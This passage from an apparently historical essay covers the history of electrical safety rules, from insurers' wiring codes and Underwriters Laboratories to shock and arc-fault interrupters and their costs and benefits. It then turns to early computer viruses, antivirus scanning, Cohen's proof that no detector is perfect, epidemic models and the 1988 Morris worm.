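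The Board could enforce its rules through insurance. On the same day, according to Day, it resolved to give owners of buildings with bare wires or open arc lamps ten days to correct them. Arc lamps, the brightest lights of the time, made light with a continuous spark between two carbon rods and could drop burning fragments. If an owner did nothing, the Board would recommend that its member companies cancel his fire insurance, a threat that a merchant with a mortgage or a warehouse full of goods could hardly ignore.

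| Hazard | New York insurers' rules, 1881 | National Electrical Code, 1897 |
|---|---|---|
| Overheated wires | Wire must have 50 percent more conductivity than the planned lamps need | A maximum current for each size of wire, and a fuse or breaker to enforce it |
| Wires touching | 2½ inches apart for incandescent lamps, 8 inches for arc lamps | The same distances for ordinary exposed wiring |
| Sparks from arc lamps | Glass globes closed at the bottom, with spark arresters near flammable goods | Much the same, with wire netting around the globe |
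| Cutting off a building | A shut-off where the wires enter | A switch, and a fuse or breaker that works automatically |

The rules on overheating changed most. A wire with 50 percent extra conductivity produces a third less heat from a given current, but this helps only as long as the owner doesn't add lamps. The 1881 rules did not require fuses. By 1897 the insurers had stopped relying on the owner's plans and wanted a device that would still work if the owner changed them.

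### Underwriters Laboratories and the National Electrical Code

An inspector could measure the distance between two wires, but insurers needed a laboratory to find out whether a switch or a fuse would work. William Merrill, an electrician, had gone to Chicago to inspect the wiring of the 1893 World's Fair, and in 1894 he persuaded insurers to pay for testing there, which was the beginning of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*, an essay on the history of fire safety, describes UL's label as a highly valued mark of quality. Buyers who knew nothing about electricity could look for the label, and insurers and inspectors could rely on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites UL as a precedent for insurers who now want to set standards for AI.

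The National Board of Fire Underwriters had adopted New York's wiring rules in 1882, but regional boards wrote their own, and by 1895 five conflicting codes were in use. In March 1896 representatives of the insurance and electrical industries met in New York to agree on one. The minutes of this National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules record a good deal of resentment. William Brophy, speaking for the National Electric Light Association, the power companies' trade body, said that the two industries had formed a joint bureau in 1890 and that its president had never called it together again. The insurers had gone on changing their rules without the electrical companies. William McDevitt, who worked for Philadelphia's fire insurers, agreed that the companies had a right to take part and said some of his colleagues had opposed inviting them.

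The electrical companies had their own commercial reasons for wanting a single code. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the trade body, complained that power companies often had to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules. A stable national standard would save power companies money and make it easier for manufacturers to sell the same switch in Boston and Chicago. The uniform boiler code was attractive partly for the same reason about eighteen years later.

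The committee sent a draft to more than 1,200 reviewers in the United States and Europe, according to PASS National. The National Board of Fire Underwriters then adopted the result, the first National Electrical Code, in place of its own rules. By 1899 all the associations behind the code had approved it, and the mill insurers had included it in their *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus*.

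The Code was a private standard, and a builder who ignored it risked only his insurance unless a city or state had enacted it into law. Governments all over the country had done so by 1950. Where the Code was law, city inspectors could enforce the insurers' rules even in uninsured buildings. Officials also joined the committee that wrote the rules. Day reports that by 1918 its members included Chicago's chief electrical inspector and engineers from New York City and the federal Bureau of Standards.

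The National Electrical Code was a private code, so it was easier to revise than a steamboat law, which Congress had to amend. The 1920 edition was the thirteenth, according to NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019), so a new one had appeared about every two years. But a city that had enacted one edition had to vote again to adopt the next, so its law could fall behind.

In 1914 and 1915 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, published a separate electrical safety code that covered, among other things, the protection of workers on live lines. This code was voluntary, unlike the rules written by a private committee that became law, but many companies used it.

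### New York's overhead wires

Fire insurers had much less reason to care about wires in the street. By the late 1880s, poles in Manhattan carried telegraph, telephone and lighting wires belonging to many companies. The wires for arc lamps ran at thousands of volts, and their insulation often decayed in the weather. If one sagged onto a telegraph wire, it could kill someone who touched the telegraph wire blocks away.

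Lawmakers already knew of the danger. By February 1882 Fall River, Massachusetts, had banned overhead electric light wires, according to a bulletin of the Edison Electric Light Co. The same bulletin reported that Edison already had six or seven miles of mains under the streets of downtown New York. In 1884 New York State ordered companies to put the wires in its largest cities underground by November 1885. They delayed, partly because suitable conduits were not ready, and most of the wires stayed overhead.

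On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, was working on a pole near City Hall. He touched a normally low-voltage wire that had come into contact with a lighting circuit some distance away. The current killed him, and his body hung in the wires above a lunchtime crowd for most of an hour.

The mayor, Hugh Grant, ordered the removal of unsafe wires. Lighting companies obtained injunctions that stopped him for about two months. A court lifted the injunctions in December, and city crews then cut down wires and poles with axes. Much of Manhattan lost its electric light, and New Yorkers celebrated the New Year by gaslight and candlelight. The companies moved their lines underground over the following years.

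The usual market pressures were weak here. A shop that bought arc light gained nothing if its supplier buried the wires, and might have had to pay more. Building insurers did not pay when linemen died. Feeks's employer did not control the wire that killed him, and because several companies shared the poles, his family might have struggled to prove in court whose current it was.

The law also worked poorly at first. The 1884 act, like the steamboat act of 1838, required companies to be safe but provided no effective way to make them comply. That changed only after a public death, and the enforcement that followed was crude, leaving residents in darkness for weeks. The city could have avoided the blackout by requiring the companies to bury their wires in stages from 1885.

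### Safety as a sales argument

Edison's companies supplied direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts through buried mains. Their main competitor, George Westinghouse, supplied alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. He transmitted it at about 1,000 volts and used transformers to lower the voltage near customers. High voltage carries power over longer distances with thinner and cheaper wires, so Westinghouse's system was a serious threat to Edison's business.

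Edison used safety to sell his system from the beginning. In January 1882 his company complained in its bulletin that fires from arc lamps had prejudiced insurers against electric light in general. In 1888 Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who used Edison's laboratory, killed dogs and other animals with alternating current to show how dangerous it was. Brown then helped arrange for New York to execute prisoners with Westinghouse generators.

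A month after Feeks died, Edison wrote in the *North American Review* that he would like to prohibit alternating current. He opposed putting the high-voltage wires underground, arguing that this would only move the deaths to manholes, houses and offices. Westinghouse replied in the next issue that gas and street traffic killed far more New Yorkers than electricity did, and that his transformers kept the high voltage out of people's homes. Gas companies, which were losing customers to both men, also encouraged the public's fear of electricity.

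Edison was right that the high-voltage wires overhead were dangerous, but he went too far in arguing that his competitor's product should be banned. Direct-current arc circuits also ran at dangerous voltages. Day told his audience in 1918 that the two kinds of current posed an equal fire hazard, except that direct current produced a more severe arc. A customer in 1889 could not have learned this from the advertising. UL was more useful to customers because the insurers who paid for its tests would lose money if it approved a dangerous product, whoever had made it.

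### What each side can claim

The wiring of buildings is a good example for people who expect engineers and markets to make technology safe. The fuse existed before most people had seen an electric lamp. Insurers issued rules within about two years, enforced them by threatening to cancel policies, and set up a testing laboratory thirteen years later. Congress passed no equivalent of the steamboat acts. The cities that enacted the Code mostly adopted rules that insurers and engineers had already agreed on.

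But the conditions were favourable. A wiring fire usually destroyed the property of the person who had chosen the wiring, and his insurer had to pay. An inspector could check the work in an afternoon. Atkinson himself, however, wrote that the mutual companies could not safely insure buildings in crowded city districts, where a careful owner might have a dangerous neighbour over whom he had no control. In those districts, a city code had the advantage of applying to the neighbour as well.

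Supporters of regulation can point to the overhead wires, where the same technology, in the same city and decade, had a very different history once strangers bore the risk. But cities took their building rules from a private committee, so supporters cannot claim that officials understood electricity better than the industry did. Not every early law was useful, either. New York took five years to enforce its 1884 act.

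Neither side can say how many fires its favoured measure prevented. The mill insurer's 23 fires show that the early hazard was serious, but we can't tell how much the rules helped without a comparable count from after they took effect. The Roots of Progress says that arson now causes more fires than electronics and appliances do, and credits many changes, including better products, testing, building codes and fire services.

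## Protection against electric shock and arcing, from the 1950s to today

Fuses and circuit breakers give little protection against electric shock, because a few dozen milliamperes (thousandths of an ampere) through the chest can be fatal, and that is too little current to trip them. A breaker may also be slow to trip when the current exceeds its limit. According to *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*, by Lee, Trotta and King, the American standard lets a 15-ampere breaker carry 30 amperes for two minutes. The three were engineers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for the safety of household goods. Breakers also miss many of the arcs that start fires. Engineers developed a separate device for each danger, beginning with shock.

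### The current a person can let go of

Electric current makes muscles contract. In the forearm, the muscles that close the hand are stronger than those that open it, so someone who grasps a live wire may be unable to release it. The largest current at which a person can still let go is called the let-go current. According to Electronics World's *Mac's Service Shop* (1969), people can stand repeated shocks below this level, but slightly more current fixes the hand to the wire, and the injury gets worse the longer they hold on.

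Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, measured the let-go current on volunteers. Each held a copper wire in one hand and rested the other on a brass plate, where assistants kept it in place. Dalziel raised the current until the volunteer tried to drop the wire and could not. The average let-go current was 16 milliamperes for men and 11 for women, according to *History of the GFCI*, an account on an electricians' forum. Electronics World reports that 134 men and 28 women took part. Published tables of Dalziel's results differ somewhat, and LibreTexts' *Electric Shock Data* cites one that gives 20 milliamperes for men.

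An average is a poor safety limit, because roughly half the volunteers could not let go at that current. Dalziel therefore also estimated the current at which 99.5 percent of people could still let go, about 9 milliamperes for men and 6 for women. Engineers had used a limit of 5 milliamperes, just below the figure for women, before Dalziel began his experiments, and his results supported it. His volunteers were mostly young and healthy, and nobody knows how well the results apply to children or to people who are old or ill.

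### How a ground-fault interrupter works

In 1961 Dalziel invented a ground-fault interrupter, a device that cuts the power when some of the current leaks out of the circuit. For example, if a bare wire inside a toaster touches the metal case, and somebody puts one hand on the case and the other on a tap, current flows through the person and the water pipe into the ground.

Both wires of the circuit pass through a ring of magnetic material inside the interrupter. Normally all the current that goes out through one wire comes back through the other, so their magnetic effects cancel, whether the toaster is drawing 1 ampere or 10. When some of the current returns through the person instead, a small magnetic field remains and produces a voltage in a coil wound around the ring. An electronic circuit amplifies this voltage and opens a switch if the difference between the two currents is too large.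 CPSC's *What Is a GFCI?* gives the threshold as about 6 milliamperes, and OCWR's *Protect You From Electrical Shock Hazards*, a guide from the office that oversees safety in Congress's workplaces, gives a range of 4 to 6 milliamperes.

The interrupter cannot limit how much current flows through the person, which depends on the voltage and the body's resistance. It limits how long the current flows. The American standard sets the longest permitted time, *t*, in seconds for a leak of *I* milliamperes:

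t = (20 / I)^1.43

The device must act within a tenth of a second at 100 milliamperes but may take more than five seconds at 6 milliamperes, which is tolerable because nearly everyone can let go at that current.

A ground-fault interrupter does not protect someone who touches both wires at once while standing on a dry wooden floor, because the current goes out through one wire and back through the other, as it would through a lamp.

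### Why dangerous arcs are harder to detect

Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous arc. A series arc crosses a gap in a single wire, such as a broken conductor in a lamp cord. The current still has to pass through the lamp, so it never rises above normal and the breaker doesn't trip. A parallel arc runs between two wires through damaged insulation. Moisture or heat lets a tiny current leak across, which chars the insulation and leaves carbon that conducts better. This can go on for months before an arc forms. The arc may draw a large current, but often in bursts too short to bend the breaker's bimetal strip and too weak to trigger its magnetic trip.

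Engineers first considered making the magnet more sensitive. In a study for the electronics industry, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) measured 1,590 outlets in 80 homes. The magnets in ordinary breakers tripped them at between 140 and 225 amperes. A breaker set at 195 amperes would have responded instantly to a short circuit at only 69 percent of the outlets, and at 56 percent when the fault was at the end of a six-foot cord. A setting of 75 amperes would have covered every outlet, but harmless equipment can briefly draw more than that. CPSC staff measured a peak of 150 amperes when they switched on 1,800 watts of ordinary light bulbs.

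An arc-fault interrupter therefore measures the pattern of the current as well as its size. A sensor measures the current, a filter picks out the frequencies typical of arcing, and a logic circuit cuts the power if the signal indicates a dangerous arc. Household current reverses direction 120 times a second, and each interval between reversals is a half-cycle. Normal sparking in an electric drill, or the chopped current from a dimmer, looks much the same from one cycle to the next, while a dangerous arc is irregular and may skip some half-cycles. The UL standard requires the device to cut the power if it detects arcing in 8 of the 60 half-cycles in a half-second period.

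Detecting a dangerous arc is much harder than detecting a leak. In a sound circuit, the difference between the outgoing and returning currents is close to zero whatever people plug in, so the designer of a ground-fault interrupter needs to know very little about appliances. The designer of an arc-fault interrupter has to distinguish dangerous patterns from those of every appliance a household might own, including ones not yet invented. A device that is too sensitive cuts off the vacuum cleaner, and one that is not sensitive enough misses real arcs. The first models passed more than 25 CPSC tests for false trips, but treadmills, televisions and fluorescent lights have still produced patterns that resemble dangerous arcs, according to IBHS's *Electrical Fires and Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupter Protection* (2017), a paper from an insurer-funded research institute.

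Arc-fault interrupters also miss some causes of fire. A poor connection can glow red-hot without arcing, and the first arc may ignite something before the device reacts.

### How the devices entered the Code

Manufacturers first sold ground-fault interrupters in 1962 as separate units, according to *History of GFCI requirements in the NEC*, a forum post by a retired contractor. Versions built into circuit breakers followed around 1968, and versions built into outlets in 1972. The National Electrical Code first required the devices for swimming pools and took decades to extend the requirement to the rest of the house. The dates below come from CPSC, IBHS and *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)*, a page by the electrical safety foundation ESFI.

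| In force from | Device | Where the Code required it |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Ground-fault | Underwater pool lights |
| 1973 | Ground-fault | Outdoor outlets |
| 1975 | Ground-fault | Bathrooms |
| 1978 | Ground-fault | Garages |
| 1987 | Ground-fault | Kitchen outlets near the sink |
| 1990 | Ground-fault | Crawl spaces and unfinished basements |
| 2002 | Arc-fault | Bedrooms |
| 2005 | Ground-fault | Near laundry and utility sinks |
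| 2008 | Arc-fault | Living rooms, dining rooms and family rooms |
| 2014 | Both | Laundry areas; also kitchens for arc-fault |
| 2020 | Ground-fault | Sump pumps and fixed outdoor equipment |

ESFI dates the outdoor rule to 1971, probably because that edition of the Code contained it but gave builders until 1973 to comply.

Arc-fault interrupters reached the Code by a different route, because a government agency began looking for a remedy before anyone was selling one. In the 1980s CPSC staff studied 149 house fires, many of which showed signs of arcing. CPSC then paid UL to look for technologies that could detect the conditions that lead to wiring fires. UL reported in September 1995 that arc detection combined with ground-fault protection was the most promising. Manufacturers developed the device, and in December 1996 a task force of their trade association, NEMA, finished a draft standard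 with UL's help. The first models went on sale in 1997.

UL published the final standard, UL 1699, in February 1999. The 1999 edition of the Code, already in print by then, included a rule for bedrooms that did not take effect until 2002. The three-year delay gave manufacturers time to meet the standard and electricians time to learn about the device. CPSC staff later explained that bedrooms came first partly because a sleeping person may not notice a fire until it is out of control.

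CPSC did not impose the requirement itself. In January 2003, its engineers asked the private committee that writes the Code to require arc-fault protection whenever an electrician replaced a home's main panel, and ground-fault protection for many more outlets (King, 2003, *CPSC Staff Proposals for the National Electrical Code*).

### Deaths from electric shock

To support these proposals, a CPSC economist estimated how many deaths wider ground-fault protection would prevent. Karels (2003), in *Economic Considerations --- GFCIs*, started from an average of 196 electrocutions a year involving consumer products in the late 1990s. He judged that 47 percent of them had happened in circumstances where extra interrupters could help. UL had estimated in 1982 that the devices were 81 to 95 percent effective, so he calculated:

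196 × 0.47 × (0.81 to 0.95) = 75 to 88 deaths prevented a year

Protecting ten more circuits would add about $50 to the cost of a new home. Karels valued the benefit at $86 to $100 over 40 years if future benefits lost 3 percent of their value for each year of delay, and at about $50 to $58 if they lost 7 percent.

This was a forecast, so figures for actual deaths have to come from other sources. NEMA (2022) gives averages for the 1970s, when the Code was just beginning to require the devices. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) gives CPSC's figures for 2011 to 2020.

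| US electrocutions per year | 1971–80 | 2011–20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving consumer products | 491 | 72 | −85% |
| All others | 610 | 203 | −67% |
| Total | 1,101 | 275 | −75% |

The US population grew by about half over the same period, so the risk per person fell even further. But the interrupters cannot have caused the whole decline, because deaths among the "others" also fell by two-thirds. That group includes people who touched power lines and many who died at work, where a device in a kitchen or bathroom could not have helped. If product deaths had fallen only by the same proportion, there would have been about 164 a year in the 2010s instead of 72.

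The gap of roughly 90 deaths a year is a crude estimate of the deaths that household interrupters prevented. It includes the effect of better appliances, such as double-insulated power tools. But it may be too low in one respect, because building sites also began to use ground-fault interrupters, which would have reduced deaths in the comparison group. Changes in how CPSC counts deaths add to the uncertainty. When Hanway and colleagues reclassified some incomplete death certificates, estimated deaths for 2011 to 2013 rose from 40 a year to between 50 and 70.

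ESFI claims that product electrocutions fell 95 percent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. CPSC's lowest count for the decade was 54, in 2012. To fall 95 percent to that level, product electrocutions would have had to start at about 1,080 a year, nearly the annual total for all electrocutions in the 1970s.

Product deaths then rose from about 60 a year to about 100 in 2018–20. A third of the reports from those years mention fractal wood burning, a craft in which people use high voltage to burn branching patterns into wood, often with a transformer salvaged from a microwave oven. A ground-fault interrupter in the wall offers little protection because the transformer's output forms a separate circuit. Current through the victim returns to the transformer, so the current in the household wires stays balanced.

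### Electrical fires

The forecast for arc-fault interrupters was even less certain. In a companion memo, *Economic Considerations --- AFCI Replacements* (2003), Karels used an average of 41,500 fires and 326 deaths a year from home wiring between 1990 and 1998. CPSC engineers reviewed fire investigations and estimated that the devices could have prevented at least half of the fires. Supporters still repeat this figure, but it is a judgment about past fires, made before anyone had observed what happened in homes with the devices.

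Home electrical fires peaked at 75,000 in 1980, according to Electrical News. They averaged 45,210 a year from 2010 to 2014, according to the National Fire Protection Association's *Electrical Fires Fact Sheet*. Arc-fault interrupters can explain very little of this fall, because the Association's Code did not require them until 2002, and then mostly in new homes and at first only in bedrooms.

More recent figures show almost no change in the number of electrical fires. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Fire Causes (2014-2023)*, which counts fewer fires as electrical, gives 23,900 for 2014 and 23,700 for 2023. The agency's figures show that deaths fell from 335 in 2013 to 185 in 2022, but not steadily, with 200 in 2017 and 295 in 2021.

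The flat totals do not prove that the devices fail. According to Karels, 85 percent of wiring fires were in homes more than 20 years old, although his source was the study of 149 fires, which was not a representative sample. If homes with arc-fault interrupters would otherwise have had the remaining 15 percent of fires in 2023, and the devices prevented half of those, they lowered the national total by only 7 or 8 percent. The yearly count varied by more than that between 2014 and 2023.

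A better test would compare fires in similar homes built just before and just after the rule, or in neighbouring states with and without it. The IBHS paper, written 15 years after the rule took effect, cites no such comparison. Its evidence for the devices is laboratory tests and the CPSC's 2003 estimate.

### The dispute over cost

Opponents of the arc-fault rule object to the cost and the false trips. AFCI Safety, a website that campaigns for the devices, blames attempts to remove the requirement on the influence of home builders. CPSC's own figures give the builders some support. Karels estimated that protecting a home would cost $175, and his estimates of the benefit depend heavily on the age of the house.

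| Expected benefit per home, if the devices prevent half of wiring fires | Future benefits discounted at 3% a year | At 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in a new home | $162–212 | $92–104 |
| Installed in a home over 20 years old | $286–336 | $181–194 |

The devices were clearly worth buying for old houses, but the rule applied mainly to new ones, where their value relative to their cost depended on the discount rate. NEMA's *Arc Fault Circuit Interrupters Using Advanced Technology to Reduce Electrical Fires* replies that new homes become old. Karels had already allowed for this by assuming that the risk in a new house would more than double after 20 years. Even that assumption may be too high. If old houses burn because of the materials and methods of their time, and not just because wiring deteriorates, a house built in 2003 may never become as dangerous.

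The price also did not fall as expected. Lee and colleagues thought that greater demand would make the devices cheaper, and Karels assumed that each would cost $15 to $20 more than an ordinary breaker. By 2017 the difference in large hardware stores was $33 to $39, which IBHS calculated would add $400 to $470 to the cost of a typical new house. IBHS called this a small price, about 0.15 percent of the house's sale price. But almost any safety device costs little compared with a house, so the comparison does not show that this one is worth the money.

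IBHS answers concerns about false trips by saying that the technology has improved and that some apparently false trips reveal a real fault. Others happen because an electrician has let two circuits share a return wire, a practice that the 2011 Code restricted. Even if this is true, a householder has no easy way to tell a hidden fault from an oversensitive device. If the power keeps going off for no visible reason, he may ask an electrician to put back an ordinary breaker, much as earlier owners put pennies behind their fuses.

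Most places that adopt the Code keep its arc-fault rules, according to IBHS, but some states have faced attempts to weaken or remove them. The organisations involved usually have money at stake. Manufacturers helped write the standard for a product that builders would then have to buy, and insurers save on claims without paying for the equipment. In December 2022, a member of a Minnesota committee moved to adopt the 2023 Code unchanged after the committee had received comments from an electricians' union and NEMA (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2022).

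### Voluntary purchase and compulsory installation

Few owners seem to have voluntarily added either device to an existing home. NEMA concedes that people seldom install arc-fault interrupters after a house is built. ESFI says 43 million American homes may lack ground-fault protection, though the figure appears to be based on the age of the houses, not a survey of their outlets. In September 2003 CPSC held a meeting called "Getting the Word Out" on how to tell the public about arc-fault interrupters.

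Demand for ground-fault interrupters was weak even though they were inexpensive and mainly protected the buyer's own household. In 2003 an outlet with one built in cost about $6, compared with $1 for an ordinary outlet. A shock at home usually injures someone who lives there or is visiting, whereas the main victims of New York's overhead wires were strangers. But the danger to any one household is very small. Karels valued the benefit of wider protection at about $4 per household a year, which is easy to ignore. In a new house, the builder chooses the wiring, and most buyers never ask about it.

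Insurers also had less reason to push for ground-fault interrupters than they once had for fuses, because a home insurer pays when the house burns down but usually not when the owner is electrocuted. They have a stronger incentive to promote arc-fault interrupters, which help prevent fires. Retrofit Magazine, citing an insurance comparison website, reports that many large insurers now offer discounts for fire prevention.

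The arc-fault rule entered the Code about a year after the first devices went on sale, so nobody found out how many builders or buyers would have chosen them without it. Ground-fault outlets had been on the market for 15 years before the Code required them in kitchens. Where a state or city enforces the Code, builders have to install both devices, whether or not the buyer has heard of them. But an old house may go decades without electrical work that triggers the rules. In the homes where Karels expected arc-fault interrupters to do the most good, installation therefore still depends largely on owners deciding to buy them.

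## Computer viruses and antivirus software, 1983 to 2001

Unlike electrical faults, computer viruses are the work of people, who can study a safeguard and find a way past it. Antivirus software is still a common example of safety without regulation, because private companies developed it quickly and hardly anyone was legally required to use it.

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, spent eight hours writing a program that spread by copying itself into other programs. His adviser, Leonard Adleman, suggested calling it a virus, although Kopriva (2024), in *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*, traces the word to about 1970. Cohen hid the virus in a new graphics program, which he announced on a shared computer's bulletin board. In each of five trials he gained full control of the computer within an hour,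 once in less than five minutes. Even users who knew about the experiment caught the virus. The administrators then banned further security experiments, including a plan to add records that could have helped track viruses.

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The virus runs whenever someone runs an infected program, and it can do anything that person has permission to do. If Bob runs an infected program he got from Alice, the virus can spread to his files, and from there to anyone who uses his programs. A worm also copies itself, but it travels across a network without attaching itself to another program. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (GAO, 1989), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, adds that a virus needs a person to help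 it spread, usually unknowingly, but a worm does not.

Most early viruses on personal computers spread slowly, on diskettes that people passed to one another. Many were boot viruses, which hide in the part of a disk that the computer reads first when it starts.

### How a signature scanner works

Early antivirus software relied mainly on signatures. A signature is a pattern of bytes, the small numbers that make up a program, that identifies a known virus. According to Cloudmark, a security company, engineers create a signature by isolating and analysing samples of the virus. They look for a run of bytes found in every copy of the virus but in no legitimate program. The antivirus company then sends the signature to its customers, whose scanners search each file and disk for it and block or clean anything that matches.

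A signature must be long enough that it is unlikely to appear in clean programs by chance. In random data, a particular pair of bytes would appear about once in every 65,536 positions, so a program of 100,000 bytes would probably contain it. A particular 16-byte sequence would almost never appear. Many real programs share standard routines, however, so engineers also have to test a new signature against a large collection of clean software.

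This method needs a sample from the first victims before it can protect anyone else. Somebody has to notice the infection and send in a copy, an engineer has to analyse it, and customers have to install the update. The delay did little harm when viruses spread by diskette. *Computer Viruses*, by White, Kephart and Chess of IBM (1995), reported on six years of incidents among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. It found that a virus took months or years to become widespread, so an owner who updated his scanner every few weeks would usually have the signature before he met the virus.

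E-mail removed this advantage. In March 1999 the Melissa virus began sending itself to up to 50 people in each infected computer's address book. Antivirus companies had signatures ready quickly, but several large firms had already shut down their e-mail to contain the virus.

### Disguised viruses

A virus writer could buy the same scanner as everyone else and change his virus until the scanner no longer recognised it. Cohen had given a simple example of the problem, in which a virus marks infected programs with the number 1234567. A scanner can look for that number, but it will miss a version that uses 123456. He also described a virus that would add meaningless instructions to each new copy of itself.

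By the early 1990s, some viruses scrambled most of their own code differently in every copy. The only readable part was a short routine that unscrambled the rest, and that routine changed too, so engineers could find no long run of bytes shared by every copy. Antivirus companies responded by running suspicious programs inside a simulated computer. A scrambled virus had to unscramble itself before it could do anything else, and the scanner could then match the unscrambled code against an ordinary signature.

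Antivirus companies also began to look for viruses they had never seen. They used heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what viruses tend to look like, and behaviour monitoring, which tracks what a program does as it runs.

| Method | What it checks | New viruses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Bytes from a known virus | Misses most of them | Small changes can defeat it |
| Heuristics | Suspicious features, such as instructions for altering other programs | Catches some | False alarms |
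| Behaviour monitoring | Suspicious actions, such as writing to the start-up area of a disk | Catches some | Legitimate programs do similar things, and the virus is already running |

Arc-fault interrupters can also mistake a treadmill for a dangerous arc, but nobody was redesigning arcs to look like treadmills.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

In Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, there is a short proof that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, *D*. An opponent can then write a program, *P*, that follows these instructions:

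1. Run *D* on *P*.
2. If *D* answers "virus", do nothing harmful and stop.
3. If *D* answers "not a virus", infect another program.

If *D* labels *P* a virus, *P* infects nothing, so it is not a virus and *D* is wrong. If *D* labels *P* as not a virus, *P* infects another program, so *D* is wrong again. The opponent can write such a program for any detector, so no detector can be perfect. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop.

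Cohen extended the result to behaviour monitoring. A compiler turns a programmer's text into a working program, and programmers sometimes use one to produce a new version of itself. That compiler is a virus by Cohen's definition, even though it is doing what its user wants. A monitor therefore has to tell legitimate from illegitimate copying, and Cohen argued that no program can do this perfectly either.

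The theorem still allows useful detectors. Engineers can write a detector for any particular virus once they have a sample. They can also build one that never misses a virus if they accept false alarms, since a computer that blocks every unfamiliar program is safe from new viruses. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others. He thought only complete isolation could be proved safe, but that people who wanted to use each other's work would not accept it.

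The proof also gives no error rate. It is consistent with a scanner that misses one virus in a million or one that misses half. In practice, virus writers who tested their work against commercial scanners were a much bigger problem than programs like *P*.

### Why imperfect protection can stop an outbreak

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted a model from the study of infectious disease. A review called *Computer Virus Propagation Models* describes the first full application of such mathematics to computer viruses as the basis of most later models. Let *i* be the share of computers with the virus. Let *b* be the number of others that an infected computer would infect in a day if all the rest were clean, and let *d* be the rate at which owners find and clean infected ones. The share then changes each day by

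b · i · (1 − i) − d · i

The term (1 − i) is there because contact with a computer that already has the virus spreads nothing. If *d* is greater than *b*, owners clean machines faster than the virus can spread, and it dies out. If *b* is greater, the virus may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it spreads until new infections and cures balance. Setting the expression to zero gives the share at that point:

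i = 1 − d/b

Suppose *b* is 0.5 a day. If *d* is 0.4, the infection settles at 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20 percent of computers. If *d* is 0.6, it disappears. The average infection lasts 60 hours in the first case and 40 hours in the second, so the virus dies out if owners find it 20 hours sooner on average, even without perfect protection.

Scanners can also prevent infection. Suppose *d* stays at 0.4, but a fifth of owners install a scanner that always stops this virus. A fifth of each infected machine's contacts then cannot spread the virus, so the effective *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If slightly more than a fifth of owners install the scanner, the outbreak ends for everybody. Owners without the scanner benefit without paying for it, which is a reason to expect people to buy less antivirus software than would be best for the group.

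The incident records fitted the model reasonably well. White and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of the thousands of known viruses had caused an incident in their sample. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), also from IBM, attributed this partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold. It also found surprisingly few infected machines in well-protected businesses. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) recommended that each organisation collect and respond to virus reports centrally. In the model, a support team that checks neighbouring computers after each report increases *d*.

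The simplest version of the model assumes that every computer is equally likely to meet every other. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* argues that real networks don't work this way. Cohen's own limited measurements in 1984 suggested that a few users did most of the sharing. A virus might survive among them even when calculations based on averages predict that it will die out, but protecting those few users would slow it greatly. When people share mainly with colleagues nearby, a virus spreads more slowly than the simple model predicts.

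Faster networks were a bigger problem. If each infected machine infected two others an hour, the infection rate *b* would be 48 a day, and a cure rate of 0.6 a day would leave about 99 percent of vulnerable machines infected.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet, which at the time linked mainly universities and government laboratories. He wanted to show that security was poor, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's decision in his criminal appeal. The worm spread by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing weak passwords and using settings that let some computers connect to others without a password.

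Morris meant the worm to go unnoticed. It checked each computer for an existing copy and normally didn't install itself if it found one. Administrators could have kept it out by faking a copy, so Morris made it install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the copies would check the same machine. A computer checked 70 times would pick up about ten extra copies. The extra copies made many machines slow to a halt or crash. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

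Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. GAO traced the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had reached 10 percent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Somebody apparently applied that percentage to the whole Internet, which had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

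The cost is even less certain. The same researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure is almost certainly too low, because two government laboratories together reported losses of $172,500, mostly in staff time. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that a few changes would have let it do so.

University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm. By late on 3 November, the day after the release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted patches for both software flaws, and most sites were clear by the following evening. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) credits an "old boy network" of experts on Unix, the operating system that the worm attacked, with spreading the news by e-mail and telephone. GAO reports that government staff played a small part, but Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine,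 gives a leading role to two scientists at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), who checked fixes and passed them on. The accounts agree that the response was improvised. Many sites disconnected themselves for safety and then could not receive the fixes, and one warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

### CERT and the criminal case

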